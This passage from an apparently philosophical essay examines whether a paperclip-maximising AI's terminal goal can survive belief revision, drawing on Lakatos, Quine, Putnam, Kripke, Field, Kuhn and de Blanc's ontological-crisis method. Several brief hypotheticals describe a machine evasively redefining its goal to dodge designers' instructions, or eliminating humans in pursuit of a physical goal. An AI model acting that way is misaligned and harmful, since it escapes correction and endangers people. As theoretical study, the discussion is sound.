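The policy protects the wording of the core, but scientists may still change what its terms apply to. Lakatos describes such a case involving the chemist William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine seemed to refute him, because careful measurements gave it a weight of about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving methods of purifying them, but the figure did not change.

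In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues recognised that atoms that behave alike in chemical reactions can differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, so the average is about 35.5. Prout's sentence was close to the truth after all, if each kind of chlorine counted as a pure element. Lakatos called this a "stretching" of the concept and considered it a change in the programme itself.

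The sentence survived only because "pure element" came to apply to different things, which a defender of insulation might see as a failure. But Lakatos distinguished such changes from what he called linguistic reinterpretation, which resolves a contradiction by reducing a theory's content. Rutherford's concept added the testable claim that physical methods could separate the two kinds of chlorine.

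Lakatos's work on mathematics contains an example of the bad kind of protection. According to a famous conjecture, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 for any polyhedron with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces. A square picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Someone could protect the conjecture by declaring that a picture frame is not a polyhedron, and do the same with every later counterexample. Eventually, the conjecture would be trivial, because "polyhedron" would just mean a solid for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

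The machine that excluded tiny clips, rusty clips and then all clips on Sundays was doing the same thing to its goal. Lakatos's standard suggests how it could do better. Suppose a designer tells it not to make the tiny clip, and it concludes that a paperclip must be able to hold paper. This new bridge belief implies that the designer will also reject a normal-sized clip made of metal too soft to grip, and will accept an oddly shaped plastic one that works. If both predictions hold, the machine has probably learned something about paperclips. If it can only add each rejected object to a list of exceptions, its reinterpretation is degenerating.

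Chalmers's test is whether the machine would have given the same verdict earlier, while Lakatos's standard is whether the new reading correctly predicts verdicts that the old one did not. Lakatos's standard can therefore distinguish a useful reinterpretation from an evasive one even if nobody can say whether the meaning of "paperclip" has changed. But it works only if there is someone whose verdicts the machine can predict and then check. In a world with no paper and no designers left, both readings of the goal would fit every verdict the machine had ever received.

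Lakatos also allowed scientists to leave a conflict unresolved. He noted that every theory has unexplained anomalies, and thought that listing them as exceptions does little harm as long as people still treat them as problems. Niels Bohr developed his model of the atom while knowing that it contradicted accepted electromagnetic theory. Similarly, the machine could obey the designer about the tiny clip, keep its goal and its bridge beliefs, and record the conflict. It would have to reason in a logic where a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos needed such a logic too. The machine could then tell its designers that their instruction might be too broad, instead of hiding the problem by redefining "paperclip".

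### Principles that make tests possible

On Lakatos's account, the core differs from the belt because scientists decide to treat it differently. Michael Friedman thinks some principles have a special position for a deeper reason. Newton introduced the calculus, his laws of motion and his law of gravitation to solve one problem, but experience does not test all three together, because the calculus and the laws of motion have to be in place before anyone can test the law of gravitation. That law describes accelerations. Without the calculus Newton could not have stated it precisely, and without the laws of motion it would not have been clear what the accelerations were relative to.

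Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, calls such principles a priori, but only relative to a theory. He takes the idea from Hans Reichenbach, who in 1920 separated two things Kant had meant by the term, that a principle is fixed for all time and that it helps constitute the objects a science studies. Reichenbach thought relativity had refuted the first idea but not the second. Newton's physics presupposed Euclidean geometry throughout space, whereas general relativity presupposes it only for infinitely small regions. *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles* describes the resulting two levels as empirical laws, which are tested directly against experience, and constitutive principles, which provide the framework for stating those laws.

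Friedman also discusses Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions. An internal question, such as whether a particular proof is valid, has an answer once we have adopted a framework of rules. An external question asks which framework to adopt. No rules are yet in place to answer it, so Carnap thought people have to choose on practical grounds. Someone who worries most about contradictions might choose a weak logic, while someone who wants to do physics easily might choose a stronger one.

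A terminal goal seems to have a similar position in an agent's planning. Whether a plan is good is an internal question, which the paperclip maker answers by estimating how many paperclips the plan will produce. A bad plan is no more evidence against the goal than an invalid proof is against the rules of logic. But Carnap's external choices serve some purpose, such as safety or convenience, and an agent with only one terminal goal has no other purpose to guide its choice of goal. If it used its present goal to decide, it would usually keep that goal, which is the conclusion of the finality argument.

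This secures the goal's role in planning but doesn't settle what the goal applies to. The machine could investigate most of physics without mentioning paperclips, so its science doesn't depend on the goal as a principle. The machine also needs ordinary beliefs to recognise a paperclip, and those remain open to revision. Even Friedman's principles change in scientific revolutions. A goal stated in terms of such a principle would be stable during ordinary science but not when the agent replaced its physics, which is when its designers would most need the protection.

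### Hinges

In the notes published as *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein described a kind of certainty that does not depend on adopting a scientific framework. He discussed statements that G. E. Moore had claimed to know, such as that he had a hand and that the Earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein agreed that people do not doubt such things, but he thought it misleading to say they know them. People usually know something because they have grounds for it, and nothing we could cite as grounds for believing that we have hands is more certain than the belief itself.

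Wittgenstein compared these certainties to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. A historian who wonders whether a document dates from 1650 takes for granted that the Earth existed then. If the historian doubted that too, no document or laboratory test could help settle the date. Wittgenstein also compared these certainties to the axis of a rotating body, which stays still only because of the movement around it.

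The hinge account differs from Lakatos's because nobody decides to protect a hinge. Interpreters disagree about what kind of certainty hinges involve. Some treat hinges as propositions that people believe without evidence, while others think they are closer to rules or to ways of acting that people do not normally put into words.

For a goal, the most interesting candidates for hinges are some of the bridge beliefs. Suppose the paperclip maker began to doubt whether the ordinary clips on an office desk are paperclips. It could not resolve the doubt by comparing them with better examples, because it has none, and if these objects are not paperclips, it does not know what it has been trying to make. A machine that treated such examples as hinges could still ask whether staples or tiny clips count, by comparing them with the ordinary clips. This would protect part of the goal's application,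 whereas protecting a sentence protects only the wording.

The protection would not extend far beyond the examples. Knowing that the clips on the desk count would not settle whether useless clips still count once the paper is gone. Hinges are also not permanent. Wittgenstein allowed that something people now take for granted may once have been in dispute. Around 1950, he gave the example that nobody had ever been to the Moon. Within twenty years this was false, and people accepted the change without losing their ability to reason. The clip example could fail similarly if the machine learned that its designers had shown it the wrong objects during training.

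### A truth that no rational revision could reject

Hilary Putnam agreed with Quine that scientists can revise principles that once seemed beyond question. But Mueller's *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction* explains that Putnam did not conclude that all statements have the same standing. A principle may be an unquestioned guide in one inquiry and a factual assumption that needs evidence in another. People can use evidence to argue about which status it has in a given context.

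Mueller also describes a familiar puzzle about revising logic. When a prediction fails, scientists infer that at least one of the assumptions that implied it is false, a form of inference called *modus tollens*. If the rules of logic are among those assumptions, someone might use *modus tollens* to conclude that *modus tollens* is invalid, which would undermine the argument for that conclusion.

In 1978, Putnam argued that at least one logical principle is safe from rational revision. He chose a very weak one, that not every statement is both true and false. Some logicians believe that a few statements, such as "this sentence is false", are both true and false, but even they accept Putnam's principle. To reject it, a person would have to accept a theory that contains every statement and its negation. That theory would predict both that the next crow will be black and that it will not be,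 and likewise for every other observation. Because the theory rules nothing out, no experience could favour it over a rival, and Putnam concluded that it could never be rational to adopt it.

Even if this argument succeeds, it does little to protect the paperclip maker's goal. A similar principle for goals would be that not every outcome is both better and worse than every other. An agent that rejected this principle could not use its goal to choose between any two actions, so in that sense it would no longer have a goal. But the principle holds for both an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible. Putnam's principle is hard to give up because it rules out so little, and a useful goal has to rule out much more. The argument might show that an agent must always have some ranking of outcomes, but not that it must keep the one it started with.

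### Whether the principle of revisability is itself revisable

The philosopher Jerrold Katz thought that Quine's position contained an exception that Quine could not admit. Katz described the position by three principles. One forbids contradictions and so determines when people must revise their beliefs, one says that any belief is open to revision, and one says that people should prefer simpler systems, which guides them in choosing a revision. If all beliefs are revisable, these principles must be revisable too. Katz argued that this is impossible:

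1. Every argument for revising a belief uses the three principles as premises.
2. Suppose someone argues for dropping one of them. Once it is gone, the argument has lost a premise that it needed, so it is no longer valid.
3. Suppose instead that someone argues that one of them is false. The conclusion then contradicts one of the premises, so the argument is unsound.
4. Nobody can therefore rationally revise the principles, although one of them says that everything is revisable.

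Katz called this the revisability paradox. Tamminga and Verhaegh, in *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved*, reply that Katz wrongly treats the principles as premises, and so as statements within a person's theory of the world. They show this using the AGM theory with entrenchment, in which an agent keeps its beliefs consistent and gives up the less entrenched ones first, but does not need to believe any sentence about consistency or entrenchment. Believing such a sentence would not be enough to make the agent follow it either. If nothing else in the agent prevented contradictions, it could believe "I never believe contradictions" and still believe both that a crate is full and that it is not.

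They compare this to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts some premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise then asks for another premise, that the conclusion follows from the enlarged set, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner has to use a rule of inference instead of stating it as another premise.

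On this view, Katz's three principles are properties of how an agent revises its beliefs. People can still change them, but doing so means adopting a different method of inquiry rather than making another revision within the old one. Likewise, an AGM agent cannot drop a law of classical logic from its beliefs, because its method puts every such law back, but someone could replace the method with one that uses a weaker logic.

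Perhaps a goal could have the same position. A machine can believe the sentence "paperclips are to be made" without acting on it, and can be built to make paperclips without believing any such sentence. The goal could be a property of how the machine chooses its actions, just as consistency is a property of how an AGM agent revises its beliefs. Ordinary revisions could not then remove it, because they only add and remove sentences.

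The comparison is weaker when it comes to subject matter. The rule against contradictions forbids believing both *p* and not *p*, whatever *p* is about, so an agent can follow it by looking only at the form of its sentences. A rule that favours actions leading to paperclips has a subject matter, so the machine needs bridge beliefs to follow it, and it revises those beliefs along with its others. Moving the goal into the machine's method therefore has the same limits as storing it apart from the beliefs.

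Some of the standards that guide revision have this problem too. Tamminga and Verhaegh quote Quine's admission that nobody knows a general way to measure simplicity or to weigh it against the wish to keep existing beliefs. Two scientists could both prefer the simpler theory but disagree about which one it is. A goal is most likely to have the same position as the rule against contradictions if the agent can apply the goal without interpreting anything. Such a goal could hardly be about paperclips, though it might be about the form of the agent's own sentences.

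### A core without a further aim

Scientists protect the core of a theory because doing so serves another aim, such as successful prediction. They kept Newton's laws because doing so had led to discoveries like Neptune, and gave them up when Einstein's theory did better. A terminal goal, by definition, serves no further aim. This difference could make the goal safer from revision than any scientific theory, or it could mean there is no reason to protect it.

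The argument that a goal is safer than a theory's core is that nothing could count as the goal's failure. If the paperclip maker worked for a century without producing a single clip, it would have good reason to change its methods but no reason to change its goal. A rival goal could not defeat it either, because the machine would judge any rival by its present goal, whereas Newton's and Einstein's theories could both be tested against the same observations. Lakatos's rule that scientists should not drop a core until they have a better one would then protect the goal indefinitely, because the machine would almost never judge another goal to be better.

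Lakatos allowed scientists to protect a theory's core dogmatically only because doing so sometimes leads to new discoveries, and he expected them to stop if it no longer did. If no result could count against the goal, no result could justify protecting it either. The agent would be allowed to explain away every difficulty forever, which is what Lakatos objected to in degenerating programmes. A Humean could reply that a goal doesn't need this kind of justification. Scientists need a reason to keep Newton's laws when the evidence goes against them, because those laws make claims about the world. A goal makes no such claim, and an agent doesn't need a further reason to want something for its own sake.

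Hume's answer is convincing about the ranking, but it doesn't apply to the bridge beliefs, which do make claims and can be wrong. Here the lack of a further aim is a disadvantage. Chemists could decide how to extend the concept of a pure element by checking which version led to better predictions. If the machine had wanted paperclips only to keep documents together, it could likewise have ruled out useless clips because they wouldn't do that. But it wants paperclips for their own sake, so it can't decide by asking what they are for. The lack of a further aim protects its goal from replacement, but also leaves the machine with little guidance in unforeseen cases.

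The goal is terminal for the machine but probably not for its designers. They presumably wanted paperclips to hold paper, so they can judge the goal as scientists judge the core of a theory, by whether it still serves their purpose. They might therefore have the machine treat its goal as fixed while keeping the power to change it themselves. If the paper ran out, they would have a reason to withdraw the goal, although the machine would not.

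## Fixing a goal by definition or by reference

A machine that pursues paperclips for their own sake has little to guide it in a case its designers did not foresee. The designers could try to settle every case in advance by defining exactly what the word "paperclip" applies to. The machine could then revise any of its other beliefs and still count the same objects as paperclips.

### Technical definitions

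Petersen raises this possibility at the end of his paper. Designers might describe a clip by its alloy, its shape and its range of sizes, each to a stated tolerance, without mentioning what the clip is for. That would settle most hard cases. A clip that meets the specification counts even in a world without paper, and a clip 20 nanometres long does not count if it is below the minimum size.

Petersen is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a simple goal. One of his reasons is that an agent's goal may depend partly on the means it could use, so an agent with an enormous range of means would have a complicated goal. He also doesn't find the possibility comforting, because a machine with this goal would have no reason to leave any paper or people in the world.

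Totschnig replies that technical terms are more precise than everyday ones but never completely unambiguous. Even a tolerance in millimetres depends on physical theories, as his example of the metre shows. If those theories turned out to be confused, the machine would have to reinterpret its specification or abandon it as meaningless.

This shows that no definition is safe from every possible change in physics, but not that such changes would affect many clips. Scientists once defined the metre by a metal bar, and they chose each later definition to agree as closely as possible with the one before. A machine that made its clips to within a tenth of a millimetre could have ignored all these changes. Papineau (1996) defends a general version of this point in *Theory-Dependent Terms*. Nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, so the definitions are imprecise,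 but this does not normally leave it unsettled what the terms refer to.

Totschnig's regress of definitions also has to stop somewhere. David Lewis argued in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that we can define a theory's new terms using terms we understood before the theory, and that we can understand a term without being able to analyse it. For a machine, though, the definitions end in its own procedures for recognising things, which it can revise as it learns.

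### Goals in the language of physics

Designers might try to avoid this by stating the goal in the most basic terms. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement achieved earlier would usually not last. A function that scored every possible arrangement would have to cover more than a googolplex of them. Most contain no stars, planets or people, and Tegmark asks who could say how good they are.

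The paperclip maker doesn't need all this, because a rule for counting clips scores every arrangement without anyone having to consider each one. Tegmark's point about time does apply to it, however, since specifying the clips' alloy and shape would not determine when to count them. Suppose one plan produces a billion clips that rust away within a year, and another produces ten million that last for a thousand years. The first plan scores higher if the machine counts after six months, and the second if it counts after five centuries.

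Tegmark allows that goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, would remain well defined however much a machine learned. He objects that nobody has reason to want them. Without gravity, for example, maximising entropy eventually makes everything uniform and unchanging. Human beings are probably not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a machine with such a goal could achieve it better by getting rid of us. Totschnig is more pessimistic about definition. He thinks a goal for every particle is impossible even in principle, because there is no unambiguous way to identify particles, positions and times.

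### Reference that does not depend on belief

So far the designers have had to describe what they want. According to the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed around 1970, a word can refer to something even if everyone who uses it describes that thing wrongly.

The theory opposes the view that a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions its users associate with it. Raatikainen (2007) explains in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science* that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held a version of that view. They concluded that when scientists replace a theory, the meanings of its terms change so much that nobody can properly compare the old theory with the new one. The second premise of the argument against insulating goals makes a similar assumption, that an agent's concepts get their content from its beliefs.

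On Kripke's account of names, someone introduces a name by pointing to an object or describing it, and others learn the name from those who were present and pass it on. A later speaker can refer to the object while knowing almost nothing about it, or having false beliefs about it, as long as each speaker intends to keep using the name for the same thing. The causal chain runs from speaker to speaker, so a name need not refer to whatever causes people to utter it.

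Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, extended the idea to words for substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes contain a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures. In 1750, before either planet had modern chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water". Yet Putnam held that the speaker on Earth was talking about H2O and the double about XYZ, just as their descendants were in 1950.

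On his account, someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take any amount of scientific work. The ordinary tests for water, such as how it looks and tastes, only pick out a standard, and something can pass all of them without being water. If the glass happens to contain gin, the speaker will not want the definition to stand, because it presupposed that the glass held the stuff people usually call water.

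Suppose that designers in 1750 had built a machine whose goal was to produce as much water as possible, and had shown it Lake Michigan as a sample. On Putnam's view, its goal was about H2O from the start, although neither the machine nor anyone else had the concept. When the machine later learned chemistry, its beliefs about what water is and how to recognise it would change, but its goal would not. If it had been filling reservoirs with XYZ by mistake, it would stop, and this would bring its behaviour closer to its original goal. The causal theory explains the goal's constancy by the substance in the lake, whereas Chalmers's criterion explains it by constancy in the machine's verdicts on described cases.

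This is the best reply to the argument from holism, because a causal theorist can accept everything Quine said about revision. Putnam agreed that we can imagine experiences that would make it rational to believe that water is not H2O. He claimed only that if water is H2O, nothing made of a different compound could be water. People can revise their belief about what water is without changing what the word "water" refers to. So the argument's first premise could be true and its second false.

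The theory also prevents one way of cheating. Compare two rules for counting a liquid as water in some possible outcome:

- It is the same liquid as whatever fills the lakes in that outcome.
- It is the same liquid as whatever fills the lakes in the actual world.

A machine that followed the first rule could drain the lakes, refill them with something cheaper and count the new liquid as water. Putnam thought that we intend the second rule. Under that rule, "water" is what Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world. The machine would not need to be an expert on water to refer to it. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people can tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

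Raatikainen points out that even if the theory holds for only some terms, scientists can use those terms to compare theories. Designers could likewise use one of those terms to state the goal.

### What counts as the same

"Paperclip" is probably a poor choice for fixing a goal by reference. Water has a hidden structure that chemists can discover, but a paperclip seems to be defined mostly by its shape and use. Petersen considers having the machine scan a sample clip and telling it to make more things like the sample. The machine would have to know which similarities matter, since a clip with the same history or the same specks of dust would also resemble the sample.

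Samples of natural substances and species raise the same difficulty, which philosophers call the *qua* problem. One tiger is a sample of tigers, but also of Siberian tigers, cats and mammals. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded that the person who introduces a name has to use some general category, such as "animal". Raatikainen stresses that this is a small concession, because the category doesn't identify the object by itself and people who learn the word later don't need to know it. The designers' beliefs when they chose the word for a goal therefore help to settle what it refers to, but the machine's later beliefs need not.

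Kuhn argues that categories of this kind can change when a theory does. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he accepts that the causal theory is very nearly right about "gold", which has picked out roughly the same samples throughout history. He thinks it fails for "water". Chemists in 1750 generally treated solids, liquids and gases as different species, and water had to be liquid to count as water. They could treat ice, water and steam as one substance in three states only after the chemical revolution of the 1780s. H2O therefore includes much that nobody in 1750 would have called water.

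The difference could change what the machine does. Suppose it has to maximise the water in a valley that holds 1,000 tonnes of ice, and it can either melt the ice or pipe in 100 tonnes of water. If only liquid counts as water, melting the ice adds 1,000 tonnes and is the better plan. If H2O in any state counts, melting adds nothing and the machine should use the pipe.

A causal theorist can answer that the samples were liquid, so "water" has always referred to liquid H2O. Kuhn agrees that this picks out the right stuff, but he objects that it gives water two essential properties rather than one, and asks why there should not be three or four. He also asks whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is really water, and whether H2O is water at the temperature and pressure where liquid and gas can no longer be told apart. He concludes that a word designates rigidly only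 between scientific revolutions, during which scientists in effect name things again.

Kuhn may have claimed too much. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* grants that the reference of such words can change, but argues that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory changes it. The case of the machine in the valley requires only that the samples leave open what the word refers to. Lake Michigan is a sample of both a liquid and a compound, and in 1750 the designers had no reason to say which they meant. Brigandt (2005), in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, finds the causal theory incomplete for a word from biology too, "homology", the relation between structures such as a human arm and a bat's wing.

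### Words that refer to nothing

A goal may also concern something that turns out not to exist. In Tegmark's example, a machine aims to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then gains a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls.

Critics often use phlogiston to argue that the causal theory cannot make sense of such failures. The chemists who introduced the word were in causal contact with oxygen when they watched things burn. If a word refers to whatever its inventors were in causal contact with, the critics say, then "phlogiston" refers to oxygen.

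Taking "phlogiston" to refer to oxygen would be disastrous in a goal. Chemists once thought that air became unfit to breathe when it was full of phlogiston. Suppose they had told a machine to remove the phlogiston from a mine. If the word referred to oxygen, the machine would have to remove the oxygen and suffocate the miners.

Raatikainen replies that the critics have misunderstood the theory. Chemists introduced the word "phlogiston" by a description, roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", rather than by pointing to a sample, and no substance fits that description. Kripke had allowed for such cases. For example, "Jack the Ripper" means something like the man who committed most of a certain series of murders, and if each murder had been committed by a different person, there would have been no Jack the Ripper.

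So the causal theory can explain why "phlogiston" is empty, but this doesn't help the machine, because if its goal refers to nothing, every outcome has the same value, as it did with the aether. The reply also gives up some of the protection the theory seemed to offer, because a word introduced by a description stops referring if the description proves false. Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that theories based on description can't account for words that keep their reference when a scientific theory changes, while critics accuse the causal theory of making reference too easy. Hao looks for a causal description that includes the relevant experimental conditions and stays exactly true when the scientific theory changes. Designers would have to find such a description before they knew the later theory.

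### One word for two quantities

Hartry Field described a different failure in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Physicists before Einstein were talking about something when they used the word "mass", but relativity distinguishes two quantities they could have meant. Rest mass does not depend on a body's speed, while relativistic mass increases with it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that there is no fact about which of the two the Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both.

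Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass stays the same when it speeds up. According to relativity, the first belief is true of relativistic mass and the second of rest mass, but no quantity makes both true. At the speeds Newtonians could study, the two masses differed by far too little to notice. For a one-kilogram ball travelling at 300 metres per second, the difference is about half a billionth of a gram.

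Suppose the Newtonians gave a machine the goal of maximising the total mass of a collection of balls, adding up the mass of each ball separately. The collection contains four balls of one kilogram each, at rest in a laboratory. If *m* is a ball's rest mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light, its relativistic mass is

*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

as Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, gives it. Under plan A, the machine accelerates all four balls to 0.6 of the speed of light. The square root is then √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so each ball has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Under plan B, the machine leaves the balls where they are and adds another that weighs half a kilogram.

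| Plan | Total relativistic mass | Total rest mass |
|---|---|---|
| A: accelerate the four balls | 5 kg | 4 kg |
| B: add half a kilogram | 4.5 kg | 4.5 kg |

Plan A is better if "mass" means relativistic mass, and plan B is better if it means rest mass. Nothing in the old goal favours either reading. The Newtonians would have said that plan A leaves the total at four kilograms, because they thought speed makes no difference to mass. But they would also have accepted dividing momentum by velocity as a way to measure mass, and that would give five kilograms.

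Physicists today usually use "mass" to mean rest mass. Petkov discusses a letter in which Einstein wrote that it is not proper to speak of *M* as the mass of a moving body. That is good advice for using the word now, but it doesn't show what people meant by it in 1800. Kuhn rejected both readings in a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes. He thought that Newtonian mass, which is always conserved, is a different quantity from Einstein's, which can turn into energy, even where physicists measure the two in the same way. If he was right, neither column of the table gives the quantity the goal was about.

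The machine can't treat this as ordinary uncertainty. When it wondered whether useless clips count as paperclips, its designers could have told it in a letter what they meant. If Field is right, no letter would help here, because the Newtonians did not mean one quantity rather than the other. Suppose the machine gave each reading a probability of 0.5. Plan A would then have an expected total of 4.5 kilograms, the same as plan B. A slightly different probability would break the tie, but no fact could make one probability more accurate than another. Adopting another theory of truth probably wouldn't help either. According to *Truth and the Absence of Fact* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Field later argued that such indeterminacy doesn't depend on the traditional view of truth as correspondence to the facts.

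The goal is still useful, though. If the machine could leave the balls at rest and add 1.5 kilograms, the total would be 5.5 kilograms on either reading, which is better than both A and B. The old goal still ranks any two plans that both readings rank the same way, and that was practically every pair before anyone could accelerate a ball to such speeds. The ranking had a gap from the start, so learning about relativity did not create it.

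Mass is the sort of physical quantity that Tegmark expected to remain well defined. His guarantee therefore holds only if the machine's physics already includes every distinction the goal will need, and the Newtonians could not have known that theirs lacked one.

### What would make a machine's symbol refer

On Kripke's account, a word keeps its reference because its users intend to go on talking about the same thing. Suppose a machine has a symbol meant to refer to water, tests for applying it and a record of the symbol's origin. The machine replaces the tests as it learns, so something about the machine has to make the symbol refer to water rather than to whatever passes the latest test.

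The machine's history may not be enough to fix what its goal refers to, even though nothing it learns can change the fact that its designers introduced the symbol with samples from a lake. Suppose two machines share this history, and both now identify H2O with a simple test that XYZ also passes. A chemist shows them that XYZ is a different compound. The first machine concludes that the test misled it and stops making XYZ. The second understands the chemistry but keeps making XYZ because it passes the test. It would be odd to say that both machines want H2O and that the second keeps making a mistake. If their goals are different, the history they share does not fully determine what those goals are.

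Perhaps the symbol refers to whatever normally causes the machine to apply it. That would explain the difference between the two machines, but the goal would no longer be insulated from revision, because a machine that changes its tests for applying the symbol also changes what normally causes it to do so. If the machine came to rely on camera images, photographs of water might become part of its goal.

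A better answer appeals to function. A smoke alarm is for detecting smoke even if steam from the shower sets it off every day, because people build smoke alarms to detect smoke. Likewise, the machine's symbol could refer to what the designers built it to track, which would stay the same while the tests changed. But the designers' purpose may be indeterminate. Newtonians who built a machine to track mass would not have built it to track one of Einstein's quantities rather than the other.

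Kuhn's account of how students learn physics suggests that training could leave such a difference hidden in the machine. Some students might learn "mass" through Newton's second law, by measuring how hard it is to accelerate things, and then discover the law of gravity by experiment. Others might learn the word through the law of gravity and then discover the second law. Both groups would agree about the mass of every object they measured. But suppose astronomers found that the Moon's orbit did not fit the theory. Students who had learned "mass" through the second law could consider changing the law of gravity but not the second law, because the second law had taught them what the word means. For students who had learned it through gravity, the reverse would be true. Two machines trained in these different ways would pass the same tests until the anomaly appeared.

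Even if philosophers settled what the symbol refers to, the machine would still act on its beliefs and make whatever it takes to be water. If it never discovers that XYZ is a different compound, it will keep filling the reservoirs with XYZ, even though its goal, on the causal theory, is still about H2O. The theory lets us call this a mistake, which is useful because it means that reinterpreting a goal is not always just a matter of choice. But only a machine like the first of the two, which treats its own tests as fallible and keeps checking them against the samples, will tend to correct the mistake.

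The designers could try to build in this attitude by writing the causal theory into the goal, replacing "water" with "whatever is the same liquid as the samples from which this symbol came". Raatikainen discusses a similar proposal, known as causal descriptivism, and argues that it inherits any problems the causal theory has and does nothing to solve the *qua* problem. The machine would also have to apply the new sentence using its beliefs about which samples those were and what makes two liquids the same. In the 1780s, chemists changed their minds about what makes two liquids the same, and a machine in the valley that learned the new chemistry from them might leave the ice frozen.

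## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

The machine in the valley can learn the new chemistry perfectly and still not know whether its goal applies to ice. The goal divides the world into water and everything else, but the machine's new model contains a compound that can be solid, liquid or gas. An agent's ontology is the set of states and entities it uses to model the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what an agent faces when it replaces its ontology but its goal still refers to the old one.

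De Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its old model, temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its goal means in the new model. De Blanc proposed that it translate the goal by a fixed procedure.

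### De Blanc's method

In de Blanc's procedure, programmers write an ontology they understand and assign a utility to each of its states. The procedure then carries these utilities over to other ontologies. De Blanc called it ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to find something better.

The procedure works on finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal from its sensors. The new state depends on the old state and the action, and the signal depends on the new state, in both cases with some element of chance. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely:

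- For each action *x*, a transition matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other.
- An output matrix *A* gives the probability of each signal in each state.

The agent's body determines its possible actions and signals, so these are the same in every model.

Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one. The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain, so that a new state counts as one old state with probability 0.7 and as another with probability 0.3. If *U* gives the utility of each old state, the translated goal is *U*∘φ, which means applying φ and then *U*. The value of a new state *s* is

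(*U*∘φ)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) *U*(*t*),

where the sum runs over the old states *t*, and φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that *s* counts as *t*.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. To measure the match, de Blanc uses each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent translates the current state into the old model with φ, uses the old model to predict the result, and translates that result back with a second map, ψ. This prediction should be close to the one the new model makes directly. Likewise, the old model's direct predictions should be close to those made by translating into the new model and back.

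The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *P* and an approximation *Q*, it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)).

It is zero when the two agree, and infinite if *Q* rules out something that can happen according to *P*. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ).

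The sums over *x* compare what the models predict about movement, and the other two terms compare what they predict about the sensors. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which gives matrices of the wrong sizes. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.)

### A corridor with five places

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall at either end leaves it where it was. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

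A computer program looked for the best maps by starting from random ones and repeatedly making small improvements. It got stuck at several solutions. The best φ from ten runs is shown below. Each column shows how a place in the new corridor translates into the old one.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
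| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave the four places the values (0, 0, 0, 1). Applying the map gives the five new places exactly the values (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc thought this was the most plausible answer.

The same matrix can translate other goals, though De Blanc did not try any. If the goal had been to stand at the third place, with values (0, 0, 1, 0), the translated values would be (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). The agent would now prefer the fourth place and consider the third about half as good.

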